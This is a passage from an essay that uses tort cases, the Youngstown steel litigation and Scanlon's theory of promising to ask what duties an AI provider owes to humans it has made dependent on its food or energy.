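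On this proposal, the provider's liability depends on which conduct was careless. If the complaint is about stopping, the provider has a good defence, because people would have been just as hungry without its resources on that day. That defence fails if the complaint is that the provider carelessly drove the last mill out of business without keeping a reserve. Without its resources at that time, the mill would have stayed open and people would now be living at 40. The farmers would therefore have a stronger case over the years of free bread than over the day it stopped. McMahan's account of providers that create the danger suggests the same conclusion.

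Steel limits the verdict on Cancellation to cases where the donor's gifts have not led the recipient to refuse aid from elsewhere. This condition is very close to the exception in comment (c), though Steel is writing about English law.

Steel suggests that the general rule mainly protects freedom. A duty to drive carefully leaves people free to do almost anything else, but a duty to keep paying the surgeon requires one particular action and commits the donor's money to someone else's use.

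### Keeping other helpers away

Failing to help can also be a crime. *Jones v. United States* (1962), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned Mary Jones, who had taken in two small children of a family friend, Shirley Green. In August 1960 two men from the gas company went into Jones's basement and found the children in filthy conditions. Three days later the police took the children to hospital, where the younger, Anthony Lee, died of malnutrition. He was ten months old and weighed less than eight pounds, compared with a normal weight of about fourteen.

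A jury convicted Jones of involuntary manslaughter. The appeal judges thought there was enough evidence that she had failed to feed the baby or get him medical care. But they overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jurors they must first find that she had a legal duty to provide for him.

Justia's *Criminal Law Cases Outline* summarises four situations in which the judges said failing to act may break a legal duty. The duty may come from a statute, a status such as being someone's parent, or a contract. It may also arise when someone voluntarily takes on the care of a helpless person and secludes them, so that nobody else can help.

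Secluding a baby matters because neighbours who never see the baby cannot feed it. If the provider has driven every other supplier out of business, people have as few other helpers as if it had hidden them. The comparison is stronger if the provider bought its rivals to close them than if it merely undersold them. It is weaker for adults than for babies, because adults could see the other suppliers disappearing and might have done something about it.

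In the later case *State v. Miranda*, the judges said that the seclusion requirement seems to have dropped out of the rule in recent years, so courts may not always insist on it. Without that requirement, people who start caring for someone helpless could have a duty to continue even if others were free to step in.

An English judge was more lenient in *OLL Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* (1997), where the complaint was that the coastguard had misdirected other rescue services. He held that the coastguard owed the victims no duty of care. Steel thinks this was a mistake. A fire brigade can be liable for turning off a sprinkler system if the fire then does more damage, and Steel considers it arbitrary to treat misdirecting a rescuer differently.

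Miller made a similar argument about the ski resort. Under the Restatement, people can be liable if they intentionally or negligently prevent a third person from giving aid, and Miller said Kuntzleman had done this to the ski patrol. O'Connor and her colleagues answered that Kuntzleman and the patrol worked for the same company, and that a company cannot interfere with itself. In their view, the company had simply decided not to attempt a rescue.

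By this reasoning, if one AI system cancels another's food deliveries and both belong to the same company, the company has merely changed its mind. If they belong to different companies, one company may have unlawfully blocked the other's aid. The distinction affects whom a court would hold liable, but the people waiting for the food go equally hungry in both cases.

### The newer American wording

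The American Law Institute has since rewritten these rules in the Restatement (Third) of Torts. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties Under the Third Restatement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2011) describes a draft of the relevant chapter and criticises parts of it. By default, people still have no duty to rescue strangers, but the drafters stopped relying on the difference between acting and failing to act, which they thought could mislead. Under section 37, the main question is whether someone's conduct has created a risk of physical harm to another person.

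Under Section 39, someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if they did nothing wrong at the time. For example, a driver who has been in a collision must try to prevent further harm to the other driver, whoever was at fault.

This rule suits induced dependence better than the older ones because it requires no promise, no fault and no choice between alternatives. The granddaughter could rely on it as easily as the farmer. They would still have to show that supplying cheap food creates a risk of hunger, which is plausible given that the farms closed. A draft of section 37 quoted by PATLA, a trial lawyers' association, would have made their case easier. It exempted only people whose conduct had not contributed to the risk, and cheap bread plainly contributed to the closing of the farms.

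The new Restatement also gives more protection to the drowning man on the rope. Section 44 applies to anyone who takes charge of a person who is in danger and cannot protect themselves. A helper who stops must not leave that person worse off than before. If the person seems to be in imminent peril of serious physical harm, the helper must also take reasonable care about that peril before stopping. The man halfway to shore therefore has a claim even though the helper has left him no worse off.

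Some relationships create duties even when no one has created a risk. Section 40 lists several, such as a railway's with its passengers, an innkeeper's with guests, and a school's with its pupils. A supplier that feeds a whole population is not on the list, but the drafters left courts free to add to it. Schwartz and Appel fear that open-ended provisions like this will greatly expand liability and leave people unsure of their duties. Courts do not have to follow the new text, and in 2009 Delaware's highest court declined to adopt any of it.

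### Promises that people rely on

A helper is easier to hold legally responsible if they have made a promise. Normally a promise is legally binding only as part of a bargain, in which each side gives something in return for what it gets. The main exception is promissory estoppel. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* traces it to cases in which people had relied on promises made without a bargain. For instance, fifty parishioners might each pledge $100 towards a meeting house, and the church might begin building before they had paid.

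Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a promise is binding if the person making it should reasonably expect the other person to act, or refrain from acting, because of it, the other person does so, and injustice can be avoided only by enforcing the promise. The original version, from 1932, also required the action to be "of a definite and substantial character". The current version dropped this requirement, lets courts limit the remedy, and covers reliance by third persons. A child whose parents sold their farm because of a promise made to the parents might therefore have a claim that she would not have under *Barnum*.

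If the provider had promised to supply food for life, and people had sold their tractors as a result, section 90 would fit well. It is much less useful if the provider only kept delivering food and let people infer that the deliveries would continue.

### The Youngstown steel mills

US Steel had run two mills in and near Youngstown, Ohio, since the early twentieth century, and they employed about 3,500 people in the late 1970s. When the company decided to close them, the workers sued to keep them open. Lambros (1980) ruled on the case after a five-day trial in *United Steel Workers, Etc. v. US Steel Corp*. Edwards (1980) gave the appeal court's decision in *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation* and detailed what managers had told the workers.

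Workers heard much of this over the "hot line", a telephone system inside the mills that played recorded messages. In September 1977 the local superintendent said there were no immediate plans to close the mills, but that their survival depended absolutely on profit. He asked every worker for help. In January 1978 a reporter asked the company's chairman whether the mills would have to close at some point, and he said "Yup". The next day William Kirwan, by then in charge at Youngstown, told workers that any closure would depend on profitability. That spring he announced the first monthly profit in a long time, and a company spokesman told the press that management had repeatedly said the works would stay open if they became profitable, and that they now were.

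In June 1979 David Roderick, the new chairman, said on television that the Youngstown plant was profitable and that the company had no plans to shut it. A spokesman repeated in early November that it had no such plans. The company announced the closure later that month.

In the meantime the workers had worked harder, and their unions had let the company merge jobs that they could have fought to keep separate. The workers had also accepted a shift schedule that saved electricity but left them fewer evenings with their families. LeRoy Benson thought about looking for another job, but his foreman told him that his future with US Steel was secure, so he stayed and bought a house. Michael Meser sent his son to a college that charged $2,000 a year instead of one he could have attended free. Frank Georges bought a house on 27 November 1979 and heard about the closure on his car radio as he drove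 home from the bank.

Lambros nevertheless rejected the claim under section 90. He concluded that a reasonable steelworker listening to the hot line would have taken the messages as a warning that the mills were in trouble and that making them profitable was the workers' best hope of influencing the company. A statement that unprofitable mills will close does not imply that profitable ones will stay open. Lambros also thought that Kirwan, whom he admired, was trying on his own to change the minds of the company's leaders and was not speaking for them.

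That explanation works for Kirwan but not for Roderick, the company's chairman. Lambros held that workers could not reasonably treat remarks to the media as promises, particularly remarks by public relations staff. But a worker deciding whether to buy a house had few, if any, better-placed sources than the chairman.

Lambros's second reason was that the mills had not become profitable. The workers measured profit as revenue minus the variable costs of making the steel. By that measure the mills made about $42 million in 1978 and $33 million in 1979, and the company expected another $32 million in 1980. But the company also subtracted fixed costs such as depreciation and administration, and on that basis it expected to lose more than $9 million in 1980. Lambros found no sign of bad faith, so he accepted the company's definition.

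Edwards and his colleagues upheld this finding and did not fully analyse the promissory estoppel claim, because it would fail anyway without profitability. They noted that any company with many plants would soon go bankrupt if it ignored its overheads. The workers replied that the managers at Youngstown had used the narrower definition themselves, both to set the target and to announce that the workers had reached it. The court held that the company could not reasonably have expected anyone to rely on a promise in those terms. This seems harsh on people who had met the only target anyone had given them. It also shows that a conditional assurance gives little protection when the party that gave it decides whether the condition has been met. For example, a provider might say it will supply people for as long as this is sustainable, and later decide that it no longer is.

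### A property right for the town

Before the trial, Lambros had suggested an argument the workers had not made. Roads and schools in the valley existed because of steel, and people had planned their lives around the mills. He thought this long relationship might have given the community a kind of property right. The right might not oblige US Steel to stay, but it could prevent the company from leaving the area "in a state of waste". The workers added the argument to their claim and asked the court to make the company include the cost of rehabilitating the town in the cost of leaving.

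Lynd (1989), one of the workers' lawyers, describes how local people came to share this idea as the steel industry collapsed in Youngstown and Pittsburgh. They began to argue that private decisions with catastrophic social consequences are really public ones.

When Lambros decided the case, he found no statute or precedent for such a right. He still wrote that the company should not be permitted to leave the area devastated after so many years. Edwards and his colleagues expressed great sympathy but held that policy on plant closures was a matter for legislatures. They pointed to the empty textile mills of New England, whose owners had moved south unhindered by legislatures or courts.

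The workers had also tried to buy the mills, with the help of federal loan guarantees. Roderick refused to sell to a subsidised competitor. Lambros ordered the company to keep the closed mills in working order for 60 days while he considered whether this refusal broke competition law. He then dismissed the claim because the workers had not yet arranged the money to make an offer. The appeal court revived the claim and sent it back to him.

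The Harvard law professor Joseph Singer defended Lambros's idea in *The Reliance Interest in Property* (1988), which he looks back on in *The Reliance Interest in Property Revisited* (2011). He argued that judges could have found such a right in the common law. Owners have never had absolute rights, he says, and they have fewer once they let other people use their property. The written terms of a contract don't settle everything the parties owe each other either, because the law also requires them to deal fairly.

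Singer proposed fairly modest remedies. A court could have given the union or the town a right of first refusal, requiring US Steel to sell them the mills at a fair market price. Or the town could have used its power of compulsory purchase and passed the mills to someone willing to run them. In either case, US Steel could have left, but it could not have deprived the town of the mills as a fallback.

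In 2011 Singer called the argument "more utopian than realistic". Congress had passed a law requiring notice of large closures, but this did not change the balance of power between companies and workers. Singer thought a slim majority of the US Supreme Court would probably accept his remedies, but state law had moved the other way. Ohio had banned most compulsory purchases that transfer property from one private owner to another, and courts in at least one state had struck down a law giving owners of mobile homes the first chance to buy the land under them. Singer concluded that the position was worse than at the time of the Youngstown case.

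A right to buy would help people in the hypothetical case less than it would have helped the steelworkers. If data centres want the farmland, its market price will reflect what digital minds can do with it, and people who have lived on free bread for decades will have little to offer for it. They would need the land at a price based on its value for farming, or as a gift.

### Would such rights keep providers away?

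The standard objection to rights like these is that they deter investment. A company that cannot leave freely may not come at all, and then the town has no mill. The running example shows when this is a good objection. Suppose a law requires every provider to maintain the shared reserve described earlier, and that without the law a provider would supply people for 30 years and leave no reserve. People then get 3,150 units over their lives without the law. With the law, they get 4,140 if the provider comes and 2,400 if it stays away. If p is the probability that it still comes, the law makes people better off on average when

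4,140p + 2,400(1 − p) > 3,150,

which is true when p is more than about 43%. A law could therefore deter half of all providers and still be worth having. If support would have lasted 50 years, though, the reserve adds less, and p would have to be above 91%. If it would have lasted only ten, people would do better even if the law kept every provider away.

The law would probably deter few providers that expected to stay a long time. A company deciding in 1901 whether to build a steel mill would not have worried much about having to offer it to the workers in 1980. But a right that grows out of a long relationship could prompt an owner to leave early to stop it from arising.

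Rights based on reliance can also be unfair to newcomers. In *Reliance in Land Use Law*, Stahl (2013) argues that American courts, by protecting homeowners who relied on existing zoning rules, have helped suburbs keep out poorer people and preserved racial segregation. The homeowners may have relied reasonably on rules that were unjust to others. Digital minds could make the same complaint about a rule that reserved energy for humans because humans had come to rely on it. But the homeowners were protecting the value of their houses, while the people in the running example need the energy to eat. The complaint is stronger against a rule that keeps people at 100 than against one that keeps them at 40.

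### Electricity in Gaza

In *Al-Bassiouni v. Prime Minister* (2008), Israel's Supreme Court accepted dependence as one ground for a duty to keep supplying people. The case concerned the government's plan to reduce fuel and electricity supplies to the Gaza Strip. The judges held that Israel had not had effective control of Gaza since withdrawing in 2005, and so had no general duty to look after the welfare of its residents. Many international lawyers dispute this. But the judges found that Israel still had some duties because of the armed conflict, its control of the border crossings, and the fact that years of Israeli military rule had left Gaza almost completely dependent on Israel for electricity.

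This last ground is unusually close to induced dependence. It does not require a promise, or that the people of Gaza chose Israeli electricity over an alternative. Children born after the dependence developed could invoke it too. But the duty was limited. The court allowed the reductions on the understanding that enough would still arrive for essential humanitarian needs, so residents could not insist on the amount they had received before.

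The judges named dependence alongside other grounds, so it is unclear whether dependence alone would have been enough for them. Israel had also governed Gaza by force, whereas the provider only offered people food. An AI economy that had taken over a population's government would be closer to the Israeli case than one that had only sold or given things away.

### Reasons that apply only to courts

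Judges often refuse a remedy for reasons that do not show the defendant behaved well. In *Miller*, O'Connor quotes the torts scholar William Prosser on the difficulty of framing a workable duty to rescue when fifty people might each fail to help the same victim. That difficulty disappears when one provider feeds everybody. Arizona also protects many people who give emergency care from liability for ordinary carelessness, so that they are not deterred by fear of a lawsuit. A passer-by who must decide in seconds needs this protection far more than a provider that has had 30 years to plan.

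The law probably lets volunteers stop helping out of spite partly because judges would find it hard to establish their motives, and because few people want help from someone a court has forced to give it. Yet a person who abandons a hiker out of personal dislike has plainly behaved badly, whether or not the hiker can sue.

The judges in the Youngstown case ruled for US Steel without saying that it owed the town nothing. Lambros thought the company should not be allowed to leave Youngstown in ruins, and Edwards and his colleagues said the problem was their lack of authority. A federal court had no power to make a company run two mills at a loss, and would have been poorly suited to supervising them. A legislature could have required US Steel to contribute to the town's recovery, and the company could have contributed voluntarily.

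The exception for people who have given up other help is better evidence about morality. It appears in comment (c), in Steel's treatment of the cancelled donation and, in a different form, in the rule about seclusion. Judges and scholars accepted it even when they were otherwise reluctant to make anyone help a stranger. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because common-law courts borrow from one another and many American judges have quoted the same Restatement. But it is hard to think of an administrative reason for the exception, since it complicates trials by requiring someone to work out what the victim would otherwise have done. The most likely reason for accepting this complication is that it seems unfair to lead people away from other help and then leave them with none.

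Promissory estoppel is a less reliable guide because it depends so much on whether anyone made a definite promise. Courts need a test they can apply years later to old recordings and newspaper cuttings. The managers at Youngstown knew the workers were making sacrifices in the hope of saving the mills, and the company benefited from the extra work. Whether it wronged them by closing the mills depends on more than whether a chairman's words on television amounted to a promise.

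## Scanlon's principles about the expectations we create

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks remarks like those of US Steel's chairman can create duties even when they are not promises. In "Promises and Practices" (1990) and chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he treats breaking a promise as one of several ways to wrong people through what we have led them to expect.

Under Scanlon's general test of wrongness, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as the basis for a free and informed agreement about how to behave. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that we apply the test by comparing the burden a principle would place on some people with the burden others would bear without it. For example, a ban on lying about food supplies burdens a supplier that wants to lie. The supplier could not reasonably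 reject the ban, because customers who sold their farms on the strength of the lie would bear a far heavier burden.

### Deception, carelessness and loss

Scanlon is arguing against David Hume, who held that promises bind us only because of a social convention. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, describes cases where Scanlon finds much the same wrong as breaking a promise, but without any convention. In one, two strangers stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's weapon at his feet. One leads the other to expect his boomerang back if he returns the spear, then takes the spear and walks off without returning the boomerang.

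Principle M, for manipulation, covers this case. Lee reproduces its wording in *Scanlon's Principle M*. Suppose someone wants you to do something you would not otherwise do. Without a special justification, they may not get you to do it by leading you to expect something in return that they do not intend to give, when they can foresee that you will lose a lot.

A provider would break Principle M if it offered food for life to farmers who sold it their land, while planning to stop once it had built its data centres. Because the wrong is the deception, the provider would have committed it even if it later changed its mind and kept feeding them. A provider that meant what it said when it made the offer does not break Principle M, even if it stops the food 30 years later.

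Principle D requires you to take due care not to give people false expectations about what you will do if you have good reason to think that they would suffer a significant loss by relying on those expectations. An honest provider can break this principle, for instance if it announces that energy will never run short but hasn't checked.

Principle L, for loss prevention, applies once the expectation exists. If you have led someone, on purpose or carelessly, to expect you to do something, and they will suffer a significant loss if you don't, the principle requires you to take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. You can do what they expect, warn them in time, or compensate them.

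A warning is in time only if people can still act on it. A month's notice would be useless to people who need three years to get their farms going again, and if data centres cover the fields, no period of notice is long enough. Money may not help either, because nobody else is selling food. The only useful compensation might then be more food, so a provider with no duty to perform could still have to keep delivering food for years.

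It would not have to deliver as much, though. Principle L covers what people lose by acting on the expectation. In the running example, that loss is the drop from 40 to 5, or 1,050 units for someone with 30 years left. A provider that kept people at 40 until they could farm again would satisfy Principle L, even if they had been living at 100.

The principle also leaves out some victims. Imagine a farmer who never believed the supplies would last and kept his tractor. His farm fails anyway, because his neighbours did believe it and the mill closed for lack of grain. His loss comes from their expectations, not his own, so Principle L, read strictly, gives him no claim. He would do better to argue that the provider helped create the danger he is in.

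### The Guilty Secret

Principles M, D and L all protect people from losses. Scanlon thinks promises also protect something else, and illustrates this with a case he calls the Guilty Secret, which Encarnacion (2016) discusses in *Contract, from promise to commodity*. A colleague named Harold asks you to promise never to reveal an old indiscretion of his. You think it is nothing to be embarrassed about, but you promise. Harold is about to move far away. He will do nothing differently because of your promise and will be unable to hold you to it.

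If you tell the story at a party next year, Harold has lost nothing by relying on you, because he never did. Yet you have wronged him, and warning him beforehand would not have helped.

Scanlon concludes that people value assurance for its own sake, and he means more by this than peace of mind. In Thomsen's example, a mother asks her elder son to promise to look after his brother on a trip abroad. She wants to stop worrying, but mainly she wants the younger boy to be safe. Encarnacion doubts that Harold's case supports such a general conclusion about promises. Harold had an interest in keeping his secret whether or not anyone assured him of it, and promises may be valuable for different reasons on different occasions.

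Principle F, for fidelity, protects the interest in assurance. Someone who has deliberately given wanted assurance must do what they said. Warning the other person that they won't is not enough, and the duty holds even if nobody relied on the assurance. Suppose a cautious woman accepts a provider's pledge of support at 100 but keeps her farm going. She could still demand the deliveries, although without them she would drop only to 40. Her neighbour gave up his farm and has 30 years left. If the deliveries stopped, he would lose 95 units a year, or 2,850 in total, of which Principle L covers only 1,050.

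Scanlon thinks nobody could reasonably reject this principle, because the duty is so easy to avoid. A speaker only has to add a warning such as "but I may change my mind". A provider might answer that people who heard the warning might have kept their farms, and the land for the data centres would have cost more. But that is why people need the principle. The provider's complaint is that it could not get the land cheaply by letting the owners think they were safe.

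### A pledge, a forecast and silence

Principle F has six conditions. A speaker owes it to a listener to do something if:

1. The speaker freely and deliberately leads the listener to expect it, unless the listener agrees to let the speaker off.
2. The speaker knows the listener wants to be sure of it.
3. The speaker is trying to make the listener sure, and has good reason to think this has worked.
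4. The listener knows that the speaker has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The speaker means the listener to know this, and knows that the listener does.
6. The listener knows that the speaker has this knowledge and intention.

The speaker must then perform unless the listener consents or there is some special justification for not performing.

The last three conditions rule out hidden influence. A provider might calm people by leaking a forged memo about its plans. They would then expect supplies to continue but would not know that the provider was trying to reassure them. The forgery would be wrong under other principles.

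One provider might pledge to supply people and their descendants for as long as they need support. A second might tell them not to worry, because trading with humans is in its own interest and always will be. A third might keep delivering and never mention the future.

| Condition | Pledge | "It will always pay us" | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deliberately raises the expectation | Yes | Yes, though philosophers dispute what people are to expect | Not if it only foresees the expectation |
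| 2. Knows people want to be sure | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 3. Tries to make them sure | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. People know of these beliefs and intentions | Yes, if it speaks publicly | Yes, if it speaks publicly | No |
| 5. It means them to know, and knows they do | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. People know this too | Yes | Yes | No |

The provider that made the pledge has a duty to keep it. It cannot discharge that duty by giving ten years' notice or by helping people back to 40. It can ask the people to release it, but if it made the pledge to each person, each can release it only from what it owes that person, so a majority vote could not waive the minority's claims. If it made the pledge to the community as a whole, the community's government could perhaps release it on everyone's behalf.

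Children are a problem for Principle F, since a newborn expects nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes two ideas that may help. Albrecht suggests that parents who make a promise to a small child can also accept it on the child's behalf. By extension, the people who heard the pledge might have accepted it for their descendants. Hallie Liberto argues that someone can accept a promise after the duty to keep it has already begun. In that case, the farmer's granddaughter could accept the pledge when she is old enough to understand it.

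The silent provider has no duty under Principle F, because it was not trying to assure anyone of anything, even if it knew that decades of steady supply would lead people to expect more. Principles D and L may still apply, because a provider can raise expectations through its actions as well as its words. If it could see the farms closing and did not mention that it might leave, it was careless, and it must now warn people in time or make good their losses. Whether its conduct also invited people to depend on it is a separate question.

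The provider that cited its own interests is the hardest to judge. On Scanlon's view, it has not made a promise. Encarnacion explains that, for Scanlon, someone who promises offers the listener a moral reason to expect performance, and a financial interest is not a moral reason. But Principle F covers more than promises, and this provider seems to meet all six conditions.

In *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, van Roojen points out that someone who mentions on the way out that they are going to the hardware store has no duty to go, because normally nobody wants assurance about it and the speaker isn't trying to give any. If someone did want assurance and the speaker were trying to give it, van Roojen thinks the speaker might have a duty to go even without having promised, and he doesn't find this absurd. On that reading, the provider that cited its interests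 is bound as firmly as the one that made the pledge.

### Jacob and his father

In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) argues that this result shows Principle F is false. His main example is Jacob, who is in his last year of high school while his country is at war. Many of his friends have enlisted, and his father is losing sleep worrying that Jacob will too. Jacob could promise not to. Instead he explains that he has no wish to enlist because he objects to the way his country is fighting, he suffers from shin splints, and he has met the love of his life, with whom he plans to go to university and work for pacifism. His father stops worrying about the war.

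Then the relationship ends, and Jacob no longer holds his ideals. He decides that the enemy is worse than his own leaders, hears about boots that would protect his legs, and loses a close friend in the fighting. He prepares to enlist and is relieved that he never promised not to.

Jacob seems free to enlist. His father's distress may be a reason to stay, but it would be a reason even if the two had never talked about it. Yet Jacob deliberately led his father to expect that he would not enlist, knew his father wanted to be sure of this, and was openly trying to reassure him.

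A defender of Scanlon might say that Jacob only led his father to expect that he would not enlist unless his reasons changed. Lewinsohn replies that a speaker can rely on a background assumption without making it part of the message. Suppose a woman whose word nobody trusts signs an enforceable contract to pay for a tennis lesson. The coach believes she will pay. He assumes that the law will not change before then, but she was trying to convince him that she would pay, not that she would pay if the law stayed the same. Similarly, Jacob wanted his father to stop worrying, which required his father to believe that Jacob would not enlist.

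The same defence would also stop promises from binding anyone. A promise gives people reason to expect performance only if they assume that the speaker will keep it. If every such assumption were a condition of the duty, breaking a promise would release the promisor from the duty to keep it.

The other line of defence relies on the words about consent in the first condition. Perhaps Jacob's father had to expect specifically that Jacob would not enlist without his consent. Lewinsohn goes through three ways to understand this:

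- The father must expect that either Jacob will not enlist or the father will consent. This follows from the plain belief that Jacob will not enlist, so if the plain belief was enough to reassure him, Jacob is still bound.
- The father must expect that if Jacob did enlist, it would be with his consent. Jacob could bring this about by adding that nothing short of a plea from his father could make him want to go. He would still seem free to change his mind.
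- The father must expect that Jacob would stay out of the army without his consent even if Jacob's own reasons changed. This comes closest to what a promise makes people believe.

To test the last reading, Lewinsohn imagines Jonah, an observant Jew whose father fears he will choose a secular college. Jonah says he is looking forward to a religious one. He adds that, according to a respected rabbi, Jewish law forbids anyone to enrol in a secular college without their parents' consent. His father therefore believes that Jonah would not enrol in one without parental consent, even if Jonah's preferences changed. They later learn that the rabbi was mistaken. Jonah's preferences do change, and he seems to break no duty to his father by enrolling in a secular college.

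Lewinsohn thinks the only way to exclude all these cases is to require an actual promise. But then Principle F would be little more than the rule that people must keep their promises, and it would no longer explain why.

Defenders of Scanlon could accept that Jacob has a duty, but then they have trouble explaining how he could have avoided it. Suppose he had given the same speech and added that he would find it demeaning to owe his father a choice that ought to be his own. This would surely leave him free to enlist, although his father would be no less certain that he won't.

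The provider that said trade would always be profitable acted much as Jacob did. It reported its reasons, people found them convincing, and then the reasons changed, perhaps because digital minds began to offer more for the same energy. If Jacob may enlist, the provider does not break a duty of fidelity by ending the trade.

The two cases differ in what the listeners did next. Jacob's father slept better but did nothing else in response. If he had been about to sell his house to move near Jacob's university, Jacob should have told him about the change of plan before the sale. People who heard the provider's reassurance sold their tractors, so under Principle L the provider owes them a timely warning or compensation, even if it owes them nothing under Principle F.

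The provider also had less reason than Jacob to leave out a disclaimer. Lewinsohn suggests that people could reasonably reject a principle that binds Jacob, because they want to be able to reassure each other sincerely without taking on a duty or saying something awkward. A son may well find it awkward to tell his worried father that his reassurance doesn't commit him to anything, whereas companies routinely put such disclaimers in their small print. A narrower principle, limited to suppliers of necessities, might therefore survive the objection. But its defenders would have to appeal to how much people stand to lose, not just to the value of assurance.

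In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) describes someone who predicts on a Friday that he will join an anti-war demonstration the next day, so that the organiser can keep him a seat on the coach. He must be sincere, his prediction must be reasonable given what he knows about himself, and he must warn the organiser if he changes his mind, but he does not have to go. Owens adds that the more confidence speakers create, the more evidence they need. Hardly anyone could have enough evidence that a trade will pay forever, so a provider that said it would "always" pay was probably careless from the start and broke Principle D, even if it believed what it said.

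### Why would anyone believe a promise?

Another objection is that Scanlon's account of promising is circular. In the Pomona College notes, A promises to mow B's lawn. A must mow it because B expects A to, and B expects this because A has promised and so must mow it.

Michael Pratt raised a version of this objection in 2001, but the best-known version is in Wallace and Kolodny's *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003). Principle F does not bind a speaker until the listener is confident that the speaker will perform. But if the listener's only reason for confidence is that Principle F binds the speaker, the listener must already be confident before that reason exists. Wallace and Kolodny think the initial confidence must come from something else, and they propose the social practice of promising. People have a duty not to exploit or undermine a useful practice, so listeners have some reason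 to expect performance, and Principle F then gives them more.

Scanlon anticipated the objection. On Thomsen's account, he replies that it is already wrong to try to convince people that you intend to do something when you do not, if it matters to them. A listener who thinks the speaker takes this seriously can infer that the speaker intends to perform, which gives the listener some confidence without relying on Principle F. The weakness of the reply is that a speaker can honestly intend to perform and later change their mind without violating the duty to tell the truth about their plans.

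Van Roojen accepts this but thinks an honest statement of intention is enough to start building the listener's confidence. He compares promising to a time when he and his partner lost each other on the road while moving in two vehicles, before most people had mobile phones. Each decided to call his parents, and they called about five minutes apart. Calling made sense for each only if the other would call too, and each could reasonably expect that. In the same way, a speaker's stated intention gives the listener a weak reason for confidence. That confidence gives the speaker a reason under Principle F to follow through, which gives the listener more confidence.

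Van Roojen also turns the charge of circularity back on the view that promises bind only because a practice already exists. On that view, it is hard to see why the first people who made promises kept them.

Encarnacion (2014), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against Wallace and Kolodny but also revises his theory. Scanlon's version implies, wrongly, that some people cannot make binding promises, such as a friend who has broken so many that nobody believes him. Encarnacion gives the central role to the attempt to provide assurance. If the attempt can create the duty, the duty does not depend on the listener believing anything, and the circularity does not arise. This change helps the sceptical farmer. Under Scanlon's wording, the provider owed him nothing because he did not believe its pledge, but it certainly tried to assure him.

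The circularity hardly matters for a provider with a long record. People who have received deliveries for 30 years have good reason, independent of Principle F, to expect more, so a pledge made at that point can bind the provider. The circularity is more of a problem for a pledge from a new AI economy, because Scanlon's reply works only if listeners believe that the speaker takes wrongdoing seriously, and they might have no idea whether the new AI economy does.

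### Trust and the power to bind oneself

According to Lewinsohn, Margaret Gilbert denies that Scanlon's six conditions create a duty owed to the listener, though she leaves open that they might create a duty owed to nobody in particular. Her doubt would matter even if the circle were harmless. If she is right, a provider that broke its pledge might act wrongly without wronging the people it had assured, and they would have no special standing to release it from the pledge or demand an apology. Van Roojen thinks the duty is naturally owed to the listener, because it exists to protect the listener's interests. This is plausible but not conclusive, since some duties, such as the duty to give to charity, benefit people without giving any of them a claim.

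*Promises beyond assurance* (Southwood and Friedrich, 2009) argues that giving assurance is neither necessary nor sufficient for creating the kind of duty a promise creates. *Promises and Trust* (Friedrich and Southwood, 2011) develops an alternative, on which someone who makes a promise invites another person to trust them to do something. If that person accepts the invitation, or at least does not reject it, breaking the promise betrays their trust.

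Trusting someone to do something, in their sense, means having some faith in the person's character. A wife who thinks her husband will be faithful only because she owns most of their wealth does not trust him to be faithful. If he has had an affair and promises not to have another, she might give him one last chance without being at all sure he will keep his word. His promise is plainly binding, but Scanlon's Principle F does not apply because he has not assured her.

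Friedrich and Southwood also discuss two prisoners on death row who need each other's help to escape. Each invites the other to rely on him, and each knows that the other has strong selfish reasons to cooperate. If one changes his mind and says so before the other has done anything, Friedrich and Southwood think he is free to withdraw. A promise would be harder to get out of, because only the person who received it could release him. The provider's claim that trade will always pay is very similar to the prisoners' invitations, because the provider asked people to trust its financial interests rather than its character. But the prisoner gave notice before his partner had relied on him, while the provider's customers have already closed their farms.

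A third kind of theory treats promising as a power to create duties just by declaring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its modern form to H. L. A. Hart and describes several versions. Joseph Raz thinks we have this power because it gives us more control over our lives, such as by making it easier to cooperate. Seana Shiffrin thinks people need it to have close relationships in which they respect each other as equals. Owens thinks the person who receives a promise often wants authority. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to decide whether you drive me, and I may want this right for its own sake as well as for information about your plans.

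These theories fit Jacob's case easily. He did not declare a duty, so he has none. They also imply that the provider that cited its interests and the one that said nothing have no duty to perform, while the one that made a pledge is bound even to people who never believed it. Owens's version also explains why people might want a pledge so badly. Without their farms, they live at someone else's discretion. A pledge would give them back some control, because the provider would need their permission to stop.

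Friedrich and Southwood object that giving someone authority is not enough to create this kind of duty. They imagine a man who gives a matchmaker absolute authority to choose his wife and then ignores her choice. He may be foolish, but he has not wronged the matchmaker as he would have if he had promised to marry whomever she chose.

Under all these theories, the provider must keep its pledge, and silence alone does not create a duty to perform. The theories differ mainly on reassurance that falls short of a promise. If a provider reassured people with facts about its own interests, it probably has no duty to keep them at 100, because Jacob's case is so convincing, but this does not excuse leaving them at 5.

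### Can an economy give its word?

If the provider is really thousands of competing systems, there may be nobody trying to reassure people. Suppose twenty suppliers each announce their plans for next year. Customers may conclude that there will be food for decades, although no supplier has told them so. The third condition of Principle F then fails, much as it does with the silent provider.

Principle L also loses much of its force. If each supplier provides a twentieth of the food and the other nineteen can make up the difference, one of them can leave without causing a significant loss, so it seems to owe no warning. Nearly the same may be true of the next supplier to leave. By the time a departure would leave people hungry, the remaining suppliers may be the ones that did least to put the farms out of business.

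Groups can make commitments if their members set out to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert holds that people create a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to commit them all together. Each must then do what they can to help fulfil it. Twenty suppliers could commit themselves in this way to keeping people fed, and none could then justify leaving by saying that the others would manage. A company can also appoint someone to speak for it. But Raz notes that we need a somewhat different explanation of why institutions should have the power to promise, because an institution has no life of its own to control.

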